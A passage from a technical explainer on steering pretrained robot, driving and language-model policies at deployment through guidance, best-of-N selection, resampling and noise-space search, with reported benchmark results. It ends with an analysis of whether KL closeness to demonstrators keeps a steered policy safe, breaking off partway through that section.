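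The real-world test used a toy kitchen and a policy trained on 60 demonstrations of putting a bowl in the microwave and 60 of putting it in the sink. A user watched the robot begin a skill and then asked for a different one. A run succeeded only if the robot carried out the skill in an order that made sense, so placing the bowl in a closed microwave was a failure.

| Steering | Followed the request | Successful | Both |
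|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Plain guidance, from a click | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Stochastic sampling, from a click | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Physical correction | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Physical correction was the most reliable way to get the robot to attempt the requested skill, but it had the lowest rate of successful completion. In 59% of the runs, the robot attempted the skill and then failed because the push had left the arm in positions that the demonstrations did not cover.

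Plain guidance did no better than no steering, but it ran at a strength of 5, compared with 100 for stochastic sampling. Higher strengths made the robot's movements incoherent without bringing them closer to the request. The gap between the two methods therefore comes largely from how much strength each can use before the movements become incoherent. Even with stochastic sampling, 27% of runs failed, compared with 10% without steering.

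### Predicting where an action leads

Users often want a result, such as an open drawer, rather than a position they could click on. DynaGuide lets them supply pictures of the result. Du and Song train a separate model that takes the current camera image and a proposed action sequence and predicts a numerical summary of the final image. These summaries come from an existing vision network called DINOv2, and the program compares the predicted summary with those of the user's pictures.

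The user can supply pictures of results to reach, $g^+$, and results to avoid, $g^-$. If $\hat z$ is the predicted outcome, guidance tries to raise the score

$$d = \log\sum_i e^{-\lVert g_i^+ - \hat z\rVert/\sigma} \;-\; \log\sum_j e^{-\lVert g_j^- - \hat z\rVert/\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly a picture loses influence with distance.

The sums matter when the goals are mutually exclusive. Take $\sigma$ as 1, and suppose one picture shows an open drawer and another a pressed button. An outcome at distance 2 from the drawer picture and 10 from the button picture scores about −2.0. An outcome at distance 6 from both, where the robot has achieved neither goal, scores −5.3. Adding the distances would instead score the two outcomes equally. Du and Song tried a version that adds them, and it did not work.

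The term for results to avoid has a different weakness. With a single picture to avoid, it keeps pushing the predicted outcome away from that picture no matter how far apart they already are, so only the policy's learned behavior keeps the robot from extreme actions. This was enough in the tests, where the robot almost never did what the pictures showed and carried out a variety of other tasks instead.

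Most of the experiments used a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch, a button and three loose cubes. The unsteered policy performed tasks more or less at random. For the fixed objects, the policy steered by DynaGuide performed the requested task 70% of the time on average, 8.7 times as often as the unsteered policy. The goal-conditioned policy, which took a goal image as input, did even better.

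That ranking reversed when the goal pictures were less exact. Du and Song put the target object in the desired position and arranged everything else at random, including the robot, as a user with a camera might do. The goal-conditioned policy then usually failed, and DynaGuide succeeded 5.4 times as often. An unfamiliar goal picture disrupts a network that takes it as input. DynaGuide never feeds the pictures to the policy, and it computes its score from about 20 of them, so some of their irrelevant details cancel out. Goal conditioning is therefore the better choice when users' requests will look like the training goals.

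DynaGuide can also bring out behaviour that the policy rarely shows. Du and Song removed 99% of the recordings of turning on the switch from the policy's training data. The steered policy still turned it on 40% of the time, more often than when they used the same score to pick the best of five samples. However, the outcome model had trained on the full data, including other versions of the desk, so it could supply much of what the policy lacked.

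Steering was tested on a real robot arm with a publicly available policy that puts a cup on a saucer. Given two cups of different colours, the steered policy placed the requested one 72.5% of the time. When a grey cup stood in front of a red one, the robot reached past the grey cup and grasped the red one in 80% of trials.

In another test, a computer mouse sat beside a cup. The policy had been trained only on cups, but the outcome model's training data included 3,648 recordings of people moving computer mice. Guidance doubled the number of times the robot went for the mouse, although it still went for the cup more often. Attempts to grasp the mouse counted as successes because the policy could not pick it up, even with guidance.

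DynaGuide leaves the policy unchanged but requires training an outcome model. This model has about 16 million parameters, almost as many as the policy it steers, and took a day or two to train on one graphics card. It also has to be trained on noisy actions, because guidance uses it to predict the outcomes of actions the policy has only partly generated. Without noisy actions in training, its ability to steer the policy dropped sharply.

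### Costs for driving

Adding a reward is simpler in driving, because many things that passengers or engineers care about are simple functions of the car's path. In *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Diffusion Planner on a million recorded scenes. About 20 times a second, it generates a new plan for eight seconds of driving, together with predictions for nearby vehicles. At one junction, it turned left, turned right or went straight on different runs when the route was hidden, but turned left as instructed when the route was visible.

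At deployment, a user can add costs for missing a target speed, driving jerkily, coming too close to other vehicles and leaving the drivable area. The collision cost is constant beyond a set distance from other vehicles and rises steeply within it, so it changes the plan only when another vehicle is near. Zheng and colleagues recommend costs like this, which vary smoothly and take effect only when needed. They also advise controlling speed through the length of the planned path, because the model has more difficulty accommodating direct changes to speed or acceleration.

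Some guidance methods compute each cost on the network's current estimate of the finished plan, so they don't need a separate model trained to evaluate noisy plans. That estimate is an average over the plans that denoising could still produce. If the car could pass a parked van on either side, the average may run straight into the van even though neither likely plan does. The guidance would then correct a path the car was never going to take.

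In one example, a vehicle approached from behind and the collision cost alone sent the car off the road. Adding a cost for leaving the drivable area kept the car on the road and out of the other vehicle's way. In another example, Zheng and colleagues hid the speed limits and set a target speed of 10 to 14 metres per second, and the car sped up smoothly into that range. These examples show that costs can be combined without retraining, but Zheng and colleagues do not measure how often guidance succeeds. The planner's strong benchmark results, including 89.9 out of 100 on one set of real-world scenes, come from driving without guidance.

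The planner also tends not to move far sideways, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to training data made up mostly of straight driving. A penalty for potholes or parked vehicles would therefore have to push the policy toward sideways movements that it does not readily produce.

Guidance also reacts slowly if the car executes a long stretch of each plan before making another. DynaGuide's robot, for example, carries out 14 actions before taking a new observation. Jiang and colleagues' streaming policy instead generates each action as the robot moves, so a moving obstacle can change the next action. In their tests on the Chase version of Push-T, a simulated block-pushing task, guided policies that executed a whole sequence before replanning succeeded in 8% to 12% of trials, compared with 30% to 36% for versions of the streaming policy.

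### Letting other models write the reward

Someone still has to write a cost for each new request. In *VLS*, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, does this from an instruction and a camera image:

1. It identifies the relevant objects, and other vision models locate points on them in three dimensions.
2. It divides the task into stages, such as grasping an orange and placing it on a plate.
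3. For each stage, it writes a short program that scores an action sequence, using distances and similar quantities that have gradients.
4. The gradients guide a batch of action sequences. The method initially pushes the sequences apart to keep them varied, and later copies the high-scoring ones and drops the others.
5. As the score improves, the guidance weakens, which leaves the fine movements to the policy. When the score crosses a threshold, the next stage begins.

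At the same simulated desk that Du and Song used, VLS succeeded on 94% of tasks with cubes and 87% of tasks with fixed objects, compared with roughly 13% and 9% for the unsteered policy. *VLS* reports a lead over earlier steering methods of up to 31 percentage points in one place and 15 to 25 in another. In a test on a real arm, where grasping the right object earned half the credit, the steered robot scored 40% at moving a mug it had never seen, and the unsteered robot scored zero.

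The gain was smaller when other researchers ran the method. *VLS* reports that it raised the success rate of the policy π0.5 from 23.7% to 36.8% on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes object positions or tasks from those in training. Using the released code, Bucker and colleagues measured a rise from 26.3% to 29.8%. With only the gradients and no copying of good sequences, success fell to 19.4%, below that of the unsteered policy. Both groups had an interest in the result, since Bucker and colleagues were comparing VLS with a method of their own.

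In *VLS*'s own tests, by contrast, the gradients mattered most, and removing them made nearly every task fail. This may be because those tests used a diffusion policy, for which the method repeats each noise level four times. It does not repeat the levels for π0.5, which generates actions with flow matching, a related technique.

Bucker and colleagues' VG-Steer builds its cost function from one successful run in familiar conditions. A vision-language model selects the distances that matter in each phase of that run, such as the gripper's height above a cube, and guidance makes the new movement reproduce how those distances changed over time. At every noise-removal step, the program tries several push sizes and uses the one that lowers the cost function most, or doesn't push if none lowers it.

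This raised success on the same benchmark from 26.3% to 37.5%, and most of the gain came from searching for a push size. With a fixed push, the same cost functions gave 23.8%, again worse than no steering. VG-Steer added about 12 milliseconds to a 61-millisecond decision, whereas the full version of VLS took about 20 times as long as the unsteered policy. In these comparisons, both methods got object positions from the simulator. VG-Steer performed substantially worse when the positions came from cameras and vision models.

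A reward can also come from a policy's own past runs. In *PPGuide*, Wang, Jha and colleagues (2026) recorded a policy's runs and labelled each one only as a success or a failure. They trained a network to predict the label and noted which moments it relied on most. They then trained a second network to recognise those moments. Its gradient pushes new actions strongly away from those that preceded failures and weakly towards those that preceded successes. They made the push towards successes weaker because a decisive action, such as closing the gripper, is right only at a particular moment.

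This makes the robot more reliable at its existing task but doesn't give it a new goal. The base policies had trained on only a tenth of the available demonstrations. In tests on eight simulated tasks, with two versions of the policy for each, guidance improved 14 of the 16 success rates. The average gain across all 16 was about five percentage points. On a task of fitting a square part onto a peg, success rose from 62% to 72%. These were the best results from a limited search over settings, so some of the gain may come from picking the best ones.

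PPGuide also provides the main evidence against stochastic sampling as a general remedy. Repeating the noise levels lowered the unsteered policy's success in 14 of the 16 cases, including a drop from 52% to 38% in one kitchen task. It usually made the guided policy worse too. Wang, Jha and colleagues have no explanation for this. Repetition may still be worthwhile when a user steers strongly toward something the policy seldom does, as in the toy kitchen.

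### Pushing inside the network

All of these methods push on the action sequence. Contrastive Direction Steering, which Gökmen and colleagues developed, changes the network's internal representation of that sequence instead. If $h$ is the representation at some noise-removal step, the program replaces it with

$$h + \sum_{k=1}^{N}\alpha_k b_k$$

where each $b_k$ is a fixed direction and $\alpha_k$ is its strength.

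Gökmen and colleagues learn 64 such directions from existing demonstrations, without labels. Training favours directions that each change the policy's output in the same way in every scene, but differently from the other directions. They then measure how far each direction moves the gripper. At deployment, a person or a vision-language model supplies a target position. In the quick version, the program picks the direction that best matches the required movement. If the gripper has to end up six centimetres further left and one direction moves it two centimetres left, the program applies that direction with a strength of 3. A slower version combines all 64 directions and adjusts their strengths by gradient descent on the distance to the target.

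Direction steering was mainly meant to improve on changing the random numbers the policy starts from, which achieves little when nearly all of them lead to the same movement. In one scene, the instruction asked for the butter at the front. From 32 random starting points, π0.5 picked up something else every time, while the steered policy picked up the butter 26 times. Searching for better starting numbers can also work, but it succeeded less often and took 9.8 seconds per decision, compared with half a second for the slower version of direction steering.

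On 62 simulated tasks that π0.5 seldom completes, steering raised its success rate from 5.3% to 20.6%, and the rates of three other policies from 1–3% to 8–10%. On a real arm, π0.5's score rose from 32% to 79%, with half credit for partial success. Random directions of the same size had no effect, so the gain depends on learning useful directions.

The simulator supplied exact target positions in these tests, which helps a great deal. A crude controller that moved the gripper straight towards the target and then handed over to the policy scored 16.7% on the same 62 tasks. But on LIBERO-PRO the crude controller lowered average success from 58.9% to 36.6%, because moving in a straight line makes no use of what the policy has learned about approaching objects and avoiding obstacles. Direction steering raised average success from 58.9% to 63.8%.

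### Where guidance runs out

Bucker and colleagues measured how far guidance extends a policy's range. They trained π0.5 on 28 demonstrations of putting cables in a bag, then placed a cable at increasing distances from the training positions, measured in standard deviations of those positions.

| Distance of the cable from the training positions | Unsteered | VG-Steer |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
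| 2 to 4.5 | 8 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
| Over 4.5 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Guidance more than doubled the success rate just outside the familiar area and made no difference further out. In the failed runs, guidance usually brought the gripper over the cable, but the policy then could not complete the grasp.

The same limit appeared when a policy trained only on cables faced a cable, a banana and a spoon, one of which was named as the target. Guidance raised the share of trials in which the robot went for the named object from 54% to 96%, but the share in which the object ended up in the bag rose only from 33% to 63%. A weak policy gains less. VG-Steer raised GR00T N1.7's success rate on the LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects from 0.5% to only 3.5%.

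Guidance can also spoil movements that were already correct. When Gökmen and colleagues changed only the wording of the instructions and not the tasks, π0.5 succeeded 96.4% of the time without steering and 84.1% with it, even though the steering used correct targets. When they changed only the objects' appearance, steering lowered success from 86.5% to 73.2%. Bucker and colleagues also found that guidance could hurt performance where the policy was already succeeding, even though VG-Steer rejects any push that fails to lower the cost. That check only compares costs, so it will accept a push that brings the gripper closer to the reference movement even if the gripper then misses the object.

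## Choosing among the policy's own proposals

In best-of-N, a program draws $N$ plans from the base policy, scores each one and carries out the plan with the highest score. Unlike guidance, this method does not need access to the policy's intermediate steps, so it works even when the policy runs on someone else's server and returns only actions. The score does not need a gradient either, so it can come from a formula, a simulator, a trained network or a person.

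### What N proposals can do

If the policy produces a behaviour with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent proposals contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If a policy proposes a behaviour with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance that at least one of $N = 32$ independent proposals contains it is 27.5%. *P3* (Simsir, Fardinfar and Oguz, 2026) calculates that 69 proposals give an even chance of finding such a behaviour and 299 give a 95% chance.

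At the earlier junction, where the base policy turns right 5% of the time, a car that picks the best of 32 proposals turns right 80.6% of the time. Only the order of the scores matters, so a reward of 3 for turning right has the same effect as a reward of 300. Best-of-N makes a plan at most $N$ times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the mistaken kerb reward does much less harm here than under the tilted distribution.

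The KL divergence from the base policy has a simple limit too. Give each plan a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, the share of the policy's plans that score below it. The rank of a single random plan is spread evenly over that range, while the rank of the best of $N$ has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

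For $N = 32$, this gives 2.50. The formula is exact when no two plans tie and an upper bound when some do. At the junction, all the plans that don't turn right tie with one another, so the true divergence is lower, at 1.93. Doubling the number of proposals raises the bound by only about 0.7.

However, these limits apply to a single decision. A car that replans 100 times makes 100 such choices, and the bounds add up to about 250 over the trip. A scorer that rates the left side of the lane slightly higher could therefore lead to a trip that the base policy would almost never make.

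### Ranking robot actions by their value

In *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024), best-of-N improved large pretrained robot policies. The method, V-GPS, scores each proposed action with a value function that also takes the camera image and the instruction as inputs.

Nakamoto and colleagues trained the value function offline on about 175,000 existing recordings, with no new robot runs. They gave the last three steps of each recording a reward of 0 and every earlier step −1, and discounted future rewards by 2% per step. An action that reaches the rewarded steps 20 steps later is then worth about −16.6, and an action that never leads to success is worth −50. The network learns to prefer actions that finish the task soon, which rules out dropping a mushroom before it is over the cloth.

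A network trained this way can badly overestimate the value of actions that appear in no recording, and best-of-N would then pick those actions. Nakamoto and colleagues therefore used Cal-QL, a training method that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the recordings, but not below what a reference policy would earn.

At deployment, the program draws 10 or 50 actions from the policy at each step. It either takes the action with the highest value $Q$ or picks one at random with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\beta)$. With enough actions to choose from, the random pick follows the tilted distribution.

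Nakamoto and colleagues tested V-GPS on twelve tasks, six on a real robot arm and six in simulation. On the real arm, it raised the average success rate of the policy Octo-small-1.5 from 24% to 44%, with 20 trials per task. Most of the failures it prevented were poor grasps and objects released too early or too late. In simulation, they used the same value function with five policies:

| Policy | Average success alone | With V-GPS |
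|---|---|---|
| Octo-small | 27% | 34% |
| Octo-base | 17% | 18% |
| Octo-small-1.5 | 2% | 18% |
| RT1-X | 12% | 14% |
| OpenVLA | 24% | 27% |

The simulated gains are somewhat overstated, because they come from the best of several settings for each policy. They also vary by task. With Octo-small, success rose from 49% to 84% on moving an eggplant over a wall into a basket, but fell from 52% to 46% on putting a spoon on a towel.

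Two controls on the eggplant task show that the method needs both the policy's proposals and the value function. Picking at random among Octo-small's proposals left success at 49%, and using the value function to choose among random actions gave 0%. When the value function was trained with IQL instead, increasing the number of proposals from 10 to 100 lowered success from 59% to 35%, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an action whose value is overestimated.

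Nakamoto and colleagues also compared V-GPS with further training. Fine-tuning Octo-small on one of the two sets of recordings lowered its average on four tasks from 30% to 22%, while V-GPS raised it from 30% to 38%. But Octo-small had already trained on those recordings, and the fine-tuning was plain imitation, so the comparison provides little evidence about retraining on a reward.

### Training a better judge

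Later work replaced the small value function with larger verifiers, models trained to judge proposed actions. For *RoboMonkey* (2025), Kwok, Agia and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter verifier on 20 million pairs of actions. In each pair, the action closer to the demonstrator's was labeled as better. The verifier therefore helps a policy imitate more accurately, but it cannot represent a goal that the demonstrators never had.

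When a perfect verifier with access to the demonstrator's action picked the best of 10,000 candidates, OpenVLA's error fell by 59%. But the same verifier needed only about 100 completely random actions to find one better than OpenVLA's usual choice. Most of the benefit came from access to the demonstrator's action, so the quality of a real verifier matters more than the number of candidates.

To save time, RoboMonkey samples only a few actions from the policy, fits a bell curve to their movements and draws the remaining candidates from the curve. It can generate and check 16 candidates in 0.65 seconds. But the candidates drawn from the curve are not the policy's own proposals. If some of the policy's samples go left around an obstacle and others go right, the curve can average them into a path that hits it, as squared-error cloning does with demonstrations.

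On four real tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, RoboMonkey succeeded in 60% of trials, OpenVLA alone in 35%, and OpenVLA with V-GPS in 30%. Each method had 40 trials, so OpenVLA with V-GPS had two fewer successes than OpenVLA alone. V-GPS also failed to help OpenVLA in the simulated tests in *RoboMonkey*, whereas Nakamoto and colleagues had found a small gain.

A verifier can also choose the wording of the request. Rephrasing an instruction can lead a robot policy to make quite different movements. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes eight versions of an instruction before the robot starts. The policy then proposes five actions for each version at every decision. A verifier called CoVer scores all 40 actions against the user's original instruction and picks the version with the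 highest average score. The robot then executes the highest-scoring action for that version.

CoVer was trained to give each recorded action a high score when it is paired with its own scene and instruction, and a low score when it is paired with other scenes and instructions. This training requires no recordings of failed attempts.

The same paper compares using a set of rephrased instructions to train the policy further with using them to train the verifier. On simulated tasks with deliberately awkward instructions, further training raised the success rate of the policy π0 from 41.5% to 44% in familiar scenes. Adding CoVer to the original policy did better than further training by 15 percentage points in familiar scenes and 12 in unfamiliar ones. Doing both worked best, with success rates of 65.5% and 62% respectively. The 22-point gain in the paper's abstract seems to come from this combined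 version. The benefit came from choosing the rephrasing well, since using a random one made almost no difference on average.

All these proposals still come from one policy and may share its mistakes. Tan, Shailesh and colleagues (2026), in *RL²-VLA*, measured when more varied proposals help. In recorded situations where π0's actions were furthest from the demonstrator's, blending in a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, brought the best candidate closer to the demonstrator's action. It moved the best candidate further away in situations where π0's actions were closest to the demonstrator's. Their system therefore follows the original policy until a failure detector raises an alarm, then blends in the second policy.

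### Improving proposals instead of only picking one

If none of the proposals is any good, ranking them cannot help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning*, respond with evolutionary diffusion, which treats the first proposals as a population to breed from:

1. The policy proposes 32 action sequences.
2. A program written by a language model for the current task scores them.
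3. The method draws a new set of 32 from the old one, with high-scoring sequences more likely to appear, often several times.
4. It adds a little noise to each sequence, and the frozen policy removes the noise again.
5. After ten rounds of scoring, selection and noise, the robot executes the best sequence.

Adding noise to good sequences creates variations on them, and the policy pulls those variations back towards learned behaviour as it removes the noise. Too much noise erases what was good about a sequence, and performance fell when Li and colleagues added more than five steps of noise.

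In six simulated tasks, evolutionary diffusion raised a policy's average success rate from 50% to 65%. Selecting once from the proposals, without evolving them, gave 54%, so most of the gain came from improving the proposals. On a real two-armed robot, average success rose from 31% to 62%, while V-GPS reached 38% with the same policy. The difference was largest on hard tasks. The policy closed a zip with two hands in 8% of trials without steering, 10% with V-GPS and 39% with evolutionary diffusion. Results were similar to those of policies fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations of each task, but each steering step took 2.4 seconds, mostly because of calls to the language model.

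Particle resampling selects among plans earlier, while they are still noisy. The program generates a group of plans together. At each noise level, it estimates how each plan will turn out and adjusts that plan's weight to match. When a few plans hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops the others. A common test for this concentration is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i W_i^2$, where $W_i$ is each plan's share of the total weight. Four plans with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective size of 1.9. That is less than half the number of plans, so the program would resample under the rule in *P3*.

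Ordinary resampling discards the group of plans after each decision, so a rare good route has to turn up again every time the robot replans. If each group has a 27.5% chance of containing the route, five groups in a row will contain it only about once in 600 attempts. Simsir and colleagues keep the group instead. After each action, their method moves every plan forward by one step, adds some noise to it and refines it using the new observation.

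In a test of this approach, a robot had to steer its arm between six pillars while avoiding four forbidden regions that were not in the training data. Best-of-N completed 34% of trials without a violation, and resampling a fresh group each time completed 48%. Keeping the plans raised these rates to 87% and 99%, respectively. In a separate test, keeping only a single plan gave a success rate of 6% because the program had nothing to choose from. Keeping plans also helped less in a maze where the only permitted route was a detour that the policy rarely took. Success there rose from 1% with best-of-N to only 21%.

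Resampling can also leave the group with too little variety, because it drops plans that look poor early on before their outcomes are known. Bodmer, Rickenbach and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, found that a resampling method solved 91% of navigation problems, more than any other method they tested, but only 56% of its solutions were distinct. Their own method, which searches over the random numbers that go into the policy, solved 81%, and nearly all of its solutions were distinct.

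### Searching over the input noise

A generative policy turns random numbers into actions. Those numbers, including any that the policy draws along the way, determine the action. A program can therefore search for numbers that lead to a good action instead of drawing them at random. Every candidate is still an output of the unmodified policy. DSRL, mentioned earlier, learns from trial runs which numbers to use, whereas the methods here run a new search at each decision.

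Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization*, apply this to policies that produce an action sequence in a single pass. Their method, INSPO, starts with 8 to 32 random inputs and repeatedly adjusts each input $x$ to reduce

$$\sum_j \max\big(\lambda_j c_j,\,0\big) + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\left(\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{d}-1\right)^2$$

Each $c_j$ is positive when the resulting movement breaks a rule, such as touching an obstacle. The second term keeps the length of $x$ near $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of random numbers in $x$. Almost all random inputs have a length close to this when $d$ is large. Among the inputs whose next few actions break no rules, INSPO uses the one that moved least from its starting point. It also keeps the better half of its inputs for the next decision.

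This method requires the gradient of the policy's output with respect to its input, which best-of-N does not. But with a one-step policy, each adjustment takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. The table shows results for pushing a T-shaped block past two obstacles that were absent from training. An episode with a collision scores zero.

| Method | Average score out of 100 | Episodes with a collision | Seconds per decision |
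|---|---|---|---|
| One-step policy, unsteered | 15.1 | 76% | 0.01 |
| Best of 32 | 28.8 | 54% | 0.01 |
| Diffusion policy with guidance, 10 steps | 64.3 | 6% | 0.09 |
| Diffusion policy with guidance, 100 steps | 65.7 | 2% | 0.89 |
| INSPO, 32 inputs | 69.3 | 0% | 0.03 |

The guidance results use a different base policy from INSPO's, one that did better without obstacles (92.3 against 81.0). INSPO therefore did slightly better than guidance despite starting from a weaker policy. There were only 50 scenarios, so the clearest differences are in speed and in the gap to best-of-N.

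That gap was wider when the obstacle crossed the robot's normal path. On ten tasks with a large language-conditioned policy, the unsteered one-step version succeeded in 8% of trials and best-of-32 in 6%, because almost none of the proposals went around the obstacle. INSPO succeeded in 80% to 86%. Guidance, again with a different version of the policy, succeeded in 50% to 60%. On a real arm, INSPO lifted a block without a collision in eight of ten trials, best-of-N in four, and the unsteered policy in two.

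Such a search can leave the demonstrated behaviour even though the actions all come from the policy. The policy can output actions that no demonstrator took, and a search can find inputs that produce them.

One reason is that the network trained only on typical inputs. If one of the input numbers is 10, which a standard bell curve almost never produces, the output is an extrapolation. The length penalty catches only some of these cases. With 100 random numbers, an input with a single 10 and 99 zeros has exactly the expected length, so INSPO doesn't penalize it. But the network will almost never have trained on such an input, because random draws spread their length over all 100 numbers.

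A search over the policy's random inputs can also find bad actions at ordinary input values. Suppose a one-step policy at the T-junction turns a single random number $x$ into a steering command of $\tanh(50x)$, where −1 is a full left turn and +1 a full right turn. Nearly every input produces one of the two turns, but the network's output changes smoothly, so between them it must pass through 0, which steers straight into the wall. Less than 1% of random inputs give a command between −0.5 and 0.5. A search that penalizes parked cars in both side roads, but not the wall, will move toward those inputs.

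Bodmer and colleagues measured a similar effect. In their navigation test, the policy had learned about the maze's walls only from training, and the search objective covered only newly added obstacles. Even without steering, the policy's paths hit the walls 38.8% of the time. Steering without checking how typical the paths were lowered this to 23.2%. Adding a penalty for finished paths that looked unlike the training data cut it to 3.9% and raised success from 67% to 81%. Because the penalty applies to the output, it can catch a bad path even when the input that produced it looks normal.

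### Ranking answers and reweighting words

A pretrained language model is also an imitative policy, because it learned to predict human text. Its actions are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In best-of-N, the model likewise generates several answers, a separate model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is used.

*WebGPT* (2021) directly compared choosing among a policy's answers with retraining the policy. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues first trained GPT-3 to imitate people who answered questions using a text-based web browser. They then trained a reward model on human judgements of which answers were better, and used it both to rank answers and to retrain the imitative model by reinforcement learning. People preferred the answer that the reward model ranked highest out of 64 to the imitative model's answer 68% of the time, and preferred the retrained model's answer to it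 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little to ranking alone.

Ranking had the advantage here of using far more computation per question, and its 64 attempts could visit many different websites before the reward model judged the results. In more recent work by Hwang and colleagues (2026), frozen models also beat reward-trained ones by making several attempts at each task.

Ranking whole answers is wasteful if an answer goes wrong early. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a separate value function to predict the reward of the finished answer from an unfinished one. It then reweights each possible next token:

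$$\pi(\text{token}\mid\text{text}) \propto q(\text{token}\mid\text{text})\,\exp\!\big(V(\text{text}+\text{token})/\beta\big)$$

Suppose a model would write "definitely" with probability 80% and "probably" with probability 20%, and the value function estimates a reward 2 points higher for "probably", the more cautious word. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of "probably" rises to 65%. The base model doesn't change, so a user can add value functions for different rewards together or adjust their weights for each request.

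Mudgal and colleagues also describe a method between these two. The model writes several versions of the next block of text, keeps the one with the highest value and continues from there. With four versions of each of ten blocks, the model writes 40 blocks, and the KL bound is 6.4, ten times the bound for a single choice among four. Best-of-N would need nearly 1,600 complete answers to reach the same bound. Choosing block by block therefore takes much less computation, but it also moves much further from the base model than choosing the best of four complete answers does.

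Reweighting tokens also compares well with retraining. In *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024), Han, Shenfeld and colleagues report that reweighting outperformed fine-tuning with PPO and DPO, two standard methods, and roughly matched choosing the best of 128 answers, with less computation.

### Search that stays close to human play

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate and then reveal their moves at the same time. A good move depends on what the others will do, so a program that assumes its opponents are perfectly rational can misjudge human players. A program that only imitates people predicts them better but repeats their mistakes.

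Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combine the two in an algorithm called piKL. An imitation policy $\tau$, trained on human games, supplies a shortlist of likely moves for each player. The search then looks for policies of the form

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,\exp\!\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big)$$

This is the tilted distribution again, with $\lambda$ as the temperature. But here the value $Q(a)$ of a move depends on the other players' policies, which the search tilts in the same way. The algorithm therefore updates every player's policy repeatedly, each in response to how the others have played so far.

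Suppose people defend a border 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, but attacking is worth 0.2 points more. The program attacks 45% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$ and almost every time with $\lambda = 0.02$.

In a version of Diplomacy without negotiation, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation policy did but played much better. In chess and Go, a search kept close to the imitation policy played better than imitation alone and also predicted human moves more accurately, presumably because good players look ahead too.

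A later version, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), uses a range of values for $\lambda$ to model its opponents as more or less human-like, but chooses its own moves with a low value that favours winning. The researchers also used the search to train new networks by self-play, so the program is not purely a steered policy. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of the program had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games.

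## Does staying close to the demonstrator keep a steered policy safe?

A mistake in a reward can send a steered car over the kerb. The usual reassurance is that steering starts from a model of sensible people and doesn't move far from it. Written out, the argument is:

1. The demonstrators avoid harmful acts.
2. A model trained on their recordings therefore gives harmful acts a low probability.
3. Steering keeps the policy close to that model.
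4. So the steered policy avoids harmful acts too.

Even if the premises are true, safety depends heavily on how low the probability is and how close the policy stays. Suppose the model gives a harmful act a probability of 1 in 10,000. A steered policy could commit the act half the time and still have a KL divergence from the model of only 3.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). A limit of 1 nat would still allow the act 16% of the time. Keeping it below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04 nats. That limit would also restrict departures a passenger wants, so a right turn that the model makes 5% of the time could rise only to about 12%.

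### Do the demonstrators and the model rule out harm?

The argument requires demonstrators to avoid the particular harm in question almost without exception, though they can be imperfect in other ways. Suppose one recorded trip in 1,000 saves time by running a red light. If a program picks the quickest of 50 proposals from a model that reproduces the demonstrations faithfully, those proposals will include such a trip about 5% of the time.

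The inference from safe demonstrators to a safe model is weaker. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that, with enough demonstrations, a cloned policy comes close to the expert, measured by the KL divergence from the expert to the clone in situations the expert visits. But that divergence barely changes if the clone occasionally does something the expert would never do, and safety depends on whether it does such things.

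Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a steered policy can have a small divergence from the model, and the demonstrators a small divergence from the model, while the policy's divergence from the demonstrators is large. Suppose demonstrators never cross a solid line, but the model gives crossing a probability of 1%. The divergence from the demonstrators to the model is only 0.01 nats. A steered policy that crosses 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.14 nats from the model, which is also small, but its divergence from the demonstrators is infinite because they never cross.

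In unfamiliar situations the recordings may say nothing about harm. For problems with a finite list of situations and actions, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* gives a formula for the cloned policy:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)+1}{N(s)+A}$$

$N(s)$ is the number of times the demonstrators met situation $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times they chose action $a$ there, and $A$ is the number of possible actions. With four actions, if the demonstrators chose the same one on all 96 visits, the other three each have a probability of 1%. In a situation they never met, every action has a probability of 25%, including the harmful ones. Neural networks don't count visits like this, but their training doesn't determine the probabilities in such a situation either.

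### A theorem about unfamiliar situations

Cohen and colleagues show that even an ideal learner has this problem. They study a Bayesian imitator, which predicts the demonstrator's actions using a weighted average of every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator chooses them. Simpler hypotheses start with more weight, because each extra bit in a hypothesis's program halves its starting weight.

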